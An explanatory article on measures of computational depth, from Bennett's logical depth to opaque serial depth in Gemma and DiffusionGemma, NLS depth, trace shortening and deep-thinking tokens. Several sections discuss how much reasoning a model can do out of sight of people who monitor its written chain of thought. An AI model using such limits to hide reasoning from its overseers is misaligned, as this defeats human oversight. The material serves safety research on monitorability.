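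Bennett also applies the idea to physical objects. Old rocks have a long but uneventful history. They contain evidence of their age, such as the proportions of different isotopes, but they are shallow if a computer can simulate the ageing quickly. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution.

Logical depth excludes padding in the computation but not in the output. If someone appends a million zeros to x, every program that outputs the longer string takes at least a million steps. Comparing depth with length helps, because *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that a row of zeros always has a low depth relative to its length.

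#### Hard tasks with shallow answers

A hard task can have a shallow answer. Finding out whether a 600-digit number is prime may take some work, but a tiny program can print "yes" or "no" immediately. The string 17,357,892 is equally shallow whether someone calculated it by long multiplication or copied it.

Giving the program the question as input solves part of this problem. Suppose the question is to factor the product of two random 300-digit primes. A program that stores one of the primes needs about 1,000 bits for it, while a general factoring program can be much shorter. If b is small, the depth of the answer is the running time of the fastest short factoring program, which is close to what an evaluator wants to know. But storing the answer to a yes-or-no question takes only one bit, so the depth is again almost zero.

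As with Kolmogorov complexity, no program can compute logical depth for every string, because a short program that is still running might eventually print the string. *Feasible Depth* proposes weaker versions based on finite-state machines and on polynomial time limits. Trivial and random sequences are still shallow under these versions. For short strings, *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) estimates depth by running a large set of random Turing machines and finding the smallest and fastest ones that print each string.

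Depth also changes with the reference machine, by up to a polynomial in the number of steps. Bennett thinks strings need at least a few thousand bits for the measure to be reasonably robust. Depth also depends on whether the machine is serial or parallel. When asked whether a pull tab from a beer can is as complex as the civilisation that produced it, Bennett replied that the gap between the two may be larger on a serial machine, which has to simulate everything in that civilisation one step at a time. On a parallel machine, simulating the other likely products of a society that makes beer cans takes no extra time.

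### Work and serial depth

On a parallel machine, the shortest possible running time depends on the longest chain of steps in which each step uses the result of the one before. The length of this chain is the serial depth, and the total number of steps is the work.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) illustrates serial depth with a small neural network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output neuron only multiplies and adds.

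| Layer | Work | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 4 multiplications + 4 replacements = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 16 multiplications + 12 additions + 4 replacements = 32 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | 4 multiplications + 3 additions = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Total | 47 | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes three additions (the work) but only two rounds (the depth), because the machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, the work rises from 47 to 159, but the depth rises only from 9 to 11.

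Serial depth therefore ignores padding that runs in parallel with the useful work. If the network did every calculation a hundred times in parallel and used one copy, its work would be a hundred times larger but its depth would stay the same. Useless steps that run in sequence are harder to exclude. Adding zero to the output a thousand times in sequence would lengthen the chain in this circuit to 1,009.

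Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such steps by defining a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They limit the circuit's size to a polynomial in the network's parameter count, because otherwise an enormous table of answers would count as a shallow circuit. But nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so evaluators calculate the depth of a particular circuit and report it as an upper bound. Idle steps therefore still count unless someone notices and removes them.

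### Opaque serial depth

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a language model can do without writing it down. They wanted to measure this because people who monitor models rely on reading the reasoning that models write. They mark some points in the computation as readable, such as the tokens the model writes, and define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation between readable points. An ordinary language model writes a token after each pass through its layers, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass, however many tokens it writes.

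Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and represents each token by 1,152 numbers. Adding up 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds, because 2^10 is too small and 2^11 is enough. Multiplying them all by weights first takes one more step, so a matrix multiplication of this size adds 12 steps to the chain. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens. The chain through one of these layers has 169 steps:

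| Part of the layer | Steps in the chain |
|---|---|
| Attention | 71 |
| Four normalisations, which rescale the numbers | 68 |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |
| Two additions that combine the results with the layer's earlier values | 2 |

In the other four layers, attention covers the whole text, which can have up to 32,768 tokens. Two of the sums then take 15 rounds instead of nine, so the chain has 181 steps. Reading in a token, the final normalisation and scoring the possible next tokens add 19, 17 and 12 steps. The upper bound is therefore

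22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 19 + 17 + 12 = 4,490.

Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model, but its bound, 11,662, is only 2.6 times as high because most of the additional arithmetic runs in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates such bounds. It gives 5,728 for the 1B model, about 28% more than the calculation by hand, because it misses some simplifications.

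The program calculates opaque serial depth from a model's architecture alone, so an untrained copy of Gemma with random weights would get the same number as the trained model. Opaque serial depth limits what a model could compute between two tokens, but it doesn't show how much of that depth the model used. The number is the same whether Gemma is adding 2 and 3 or attempting a proof.

#### DiffusionGemma

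What counts as readable can matter more than anything else in the calculation. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block several times. From one revision to the next, it passes on the tokens and a list of numbers for each position, which mixes the tokens it considers likely there. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds for it and for the comparable Gemma 4 model:

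| Model | Opaque serial depth, upper bound |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate states are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma's bound is 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 under one assumption and 28.6 times under the other. The higher figure also assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the figure about a third as large.

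To test whether the intermediate states are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% in each mixture. The model's benchmark scores stayed about the same. Even in the earliest revisions, over 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text. This supports the lower figure, at least for this model. But the final text alone isn't always enough to follow the reasoning. When asked for a number sequence with the word "Gold" in place of a final digit 3, the model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next terms, and only then replaced it.

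Comparisons between architectures are less reliable, because the bounds may not be equally tight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave bounds of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They took this as a sign that mixtures of experts are shallower, but the mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers and was given a much shorter text. In Engels and colleagues' results, the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B has a higher bound than the larger Gemma 4 31B (13,750).

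#### Redwood Research's version

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called NLS depth, which changed the rules for both what is readable and what counts as one step. The work first appeared as a blog post in September 2026. The researchers work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

In NLS depth, a token counts as readable if the model originally learned to write it by imitating text or other material that people understand. The definition also requires that developers have not added outputs without such a meaning, or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. A company can check these conditions before it trains a model. The disadvantage is that written reasoning still counts as readable even if ordinary training later turns it into gibberish.

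A single step can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero takes three steps in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count but one under this definition. Two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers also fit into one 32-bit value, and most of the normalisation can run alongside other work. These changes shorten the chain through a layer from 169 to 73 steps, or from 181 to 79 in layers where attention covers the whole text. The bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954 steps, though the model is the same.

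These measures can still count some padding. Every layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro contains two loops that repeatedly rescale a table of 16 numbers. Each loop adds 100 steps, so over 61 layers they add 12,200. Without them, the longest remaining chain is 25% shorter. The loops have no learned parameters and need very little arithmetic, and Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw in their definition that the loops count so heavily.

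Steps that could handle 256-bit values would solve this problem, because each loop would fit into a single step, but a loop over a larger table would still count. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers of secret models report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way, which would cancel out much of the effect of the choice of step.

### Shortening a reasoning trace

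Measures of one actual attempt start from its trace, the working a model writes before its answer. An evaluator can delete more and more of a successful trace, having the model answer from what remains each time, until the success rate falls. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with the full trace of 4,000 tokens, 90% with 600 of those tokens, and 55% with 400. By this test, 600 tokens were enough and the other 3,400 were padding. The evaluator also has to delete any statement of the final answer, because otherwise a trace containing only "the answer is 8" would pass.

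Shortening removes repetition and empty remarks, but it also removes the search for a method. If a model tries nine wrong approaches before it finds the right one, only the working for the right one is needed to reach the answer, so the shortened trace looks like the work of a solver that knew the method from the start. The order of deletion also matters. If a result appears twice, the evaluator can remove either copy but not both, and the choice may affect the length of the final trace.

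Words such as "wait" and "but" are obvious candidates for deletion. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found an average of 106 such words per response across 6,023 model responses, with "wait" making up 37% of them. The study concludes that effective reasoning doesn't need these words and that leaving them out often makes it more efficient. It does not measure how short a trace can become before the model starts to fail.

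### Deep-thinking tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal state instead of deleting text. After each layer, one can convert that state into a prediction of the next token. The prediction usually settles after a few layers for common words such as "and", but often keeps changing until near the last layer for the token after an equals sign.

Chen and colleagues compare each layer's prediction with the final layer's, using a measure of difference that is zero when the two agree. They count the prediction as settled at the first layer where the difference is 0.5 or less. They call a token a deep-thinking token if its prediction settles at least 85% of the way through the layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model.

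Researchers tested eight versions of open reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses per question. For each model and question set, they sorted the responses into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and compared the groups' accuracy. Accuracy had an average correlation of 0.687 with this share and −0.594 with the number of tokens, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often.

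The improvement over token counts is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Ranking responses from longest to shortest gives a correlation of +0.594 without looking inside the model. Correlations between five group averages also tend to be high. For individual models and question sets, the correlation with the share of deep-thinking tokens ranged from −0.657 to 0.976 and was negative in two of the 32 cases. Chen and colleagues varied the threshold in only one case, where using 0.25 instead of 0.5 weakened the relationship.

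They also used the measure to choose among answers. For each problem, a model generated 48 responses, and the most common answer among all or half of them won. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on the AIME 2025 contest:

| Responses that vote | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 92.7% | 307,600 |
| Longest 24 | 86.7% | 307,600 |
| Shortest 24 | 87.3% | 255,700 |
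| 24 with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens | 94.7% | 155,400 |

The last method takes half as much computation because it calculates the share from the first 50 tokens and then stops 24 of the 48 responses. Any rule that selects responses this early would save about as much. The gain in accuracy over voting with all 48 amounts to less than one of the contest's 30 problems.

Calculating the share from the whole response gave 94.0%, no better than calculating it from the first 50 tokens. A typical response has about 6,400 tokens, so the first 50 can contain hardly any of the work of solving the problem. The share may therefore partly reflect how a response begins rather than how much useful computation it contains.

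The number of deep-thinking tokens measures computational cost better than their share does. Suppose 600 of a trace's 4,000 tokens are deep-thinking tokens. Adding 4,000 tokens of easily predicted text leaves the number at 600 but halves the share from 15% to 7.5%, which makes the attempt look less demanding. Calculating either figure requires access to the model's internal layers, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

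### One padded attempt

Suppose Gemma 3 1B multiplies 4,827 by 3,596 correctly in 300 tokens. In a padded attempt, it writes the same 300 tokens, plus 700 that restate its results and 500 in which it multiplies two unrelated numbers. Assume that 20% of the tokens in the multiplications and 5% of those in the restatements are deep-thinking tokens, and that the model needs 250 of the original 300 tokens to succeed. The serial depths come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula for Gemma, ignoring the prompt.

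| Measure | Original attempt | Padded attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 300 | 1,500 |
| Logical depth of the answer | Same | Same |
| Opaque serial depth, upper bound | 4,442 | 4,458 |
| Serial depth of the whole attempt, upper bound | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Tokens left after shortening | 250 | 250 |
| Deep-thinking tokens | 60 | 195 |

Logical depth is the same for both attempts because they end in the same eight digits, and it would be the same if the model had copied the digits. Opaque serial depth rises by only 16 steps, which come from attention to a longer text. But it would be just as high for any other task with the same number of tokens.

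The serial depth of the whole attempt is the depth of one pass times the number of passes. Each token can depend on all the earlier ones, so this bound includes the restatements and the unrelated multiplication, even though the answer needs neither. Shortening the attempt removes both but requires many reruns. The count of deep-thinking tokens leaves out most of the restatements but includes 100 tokens from the unrelated multiplication, because its digits are just as hard to predict as those the answer needs.
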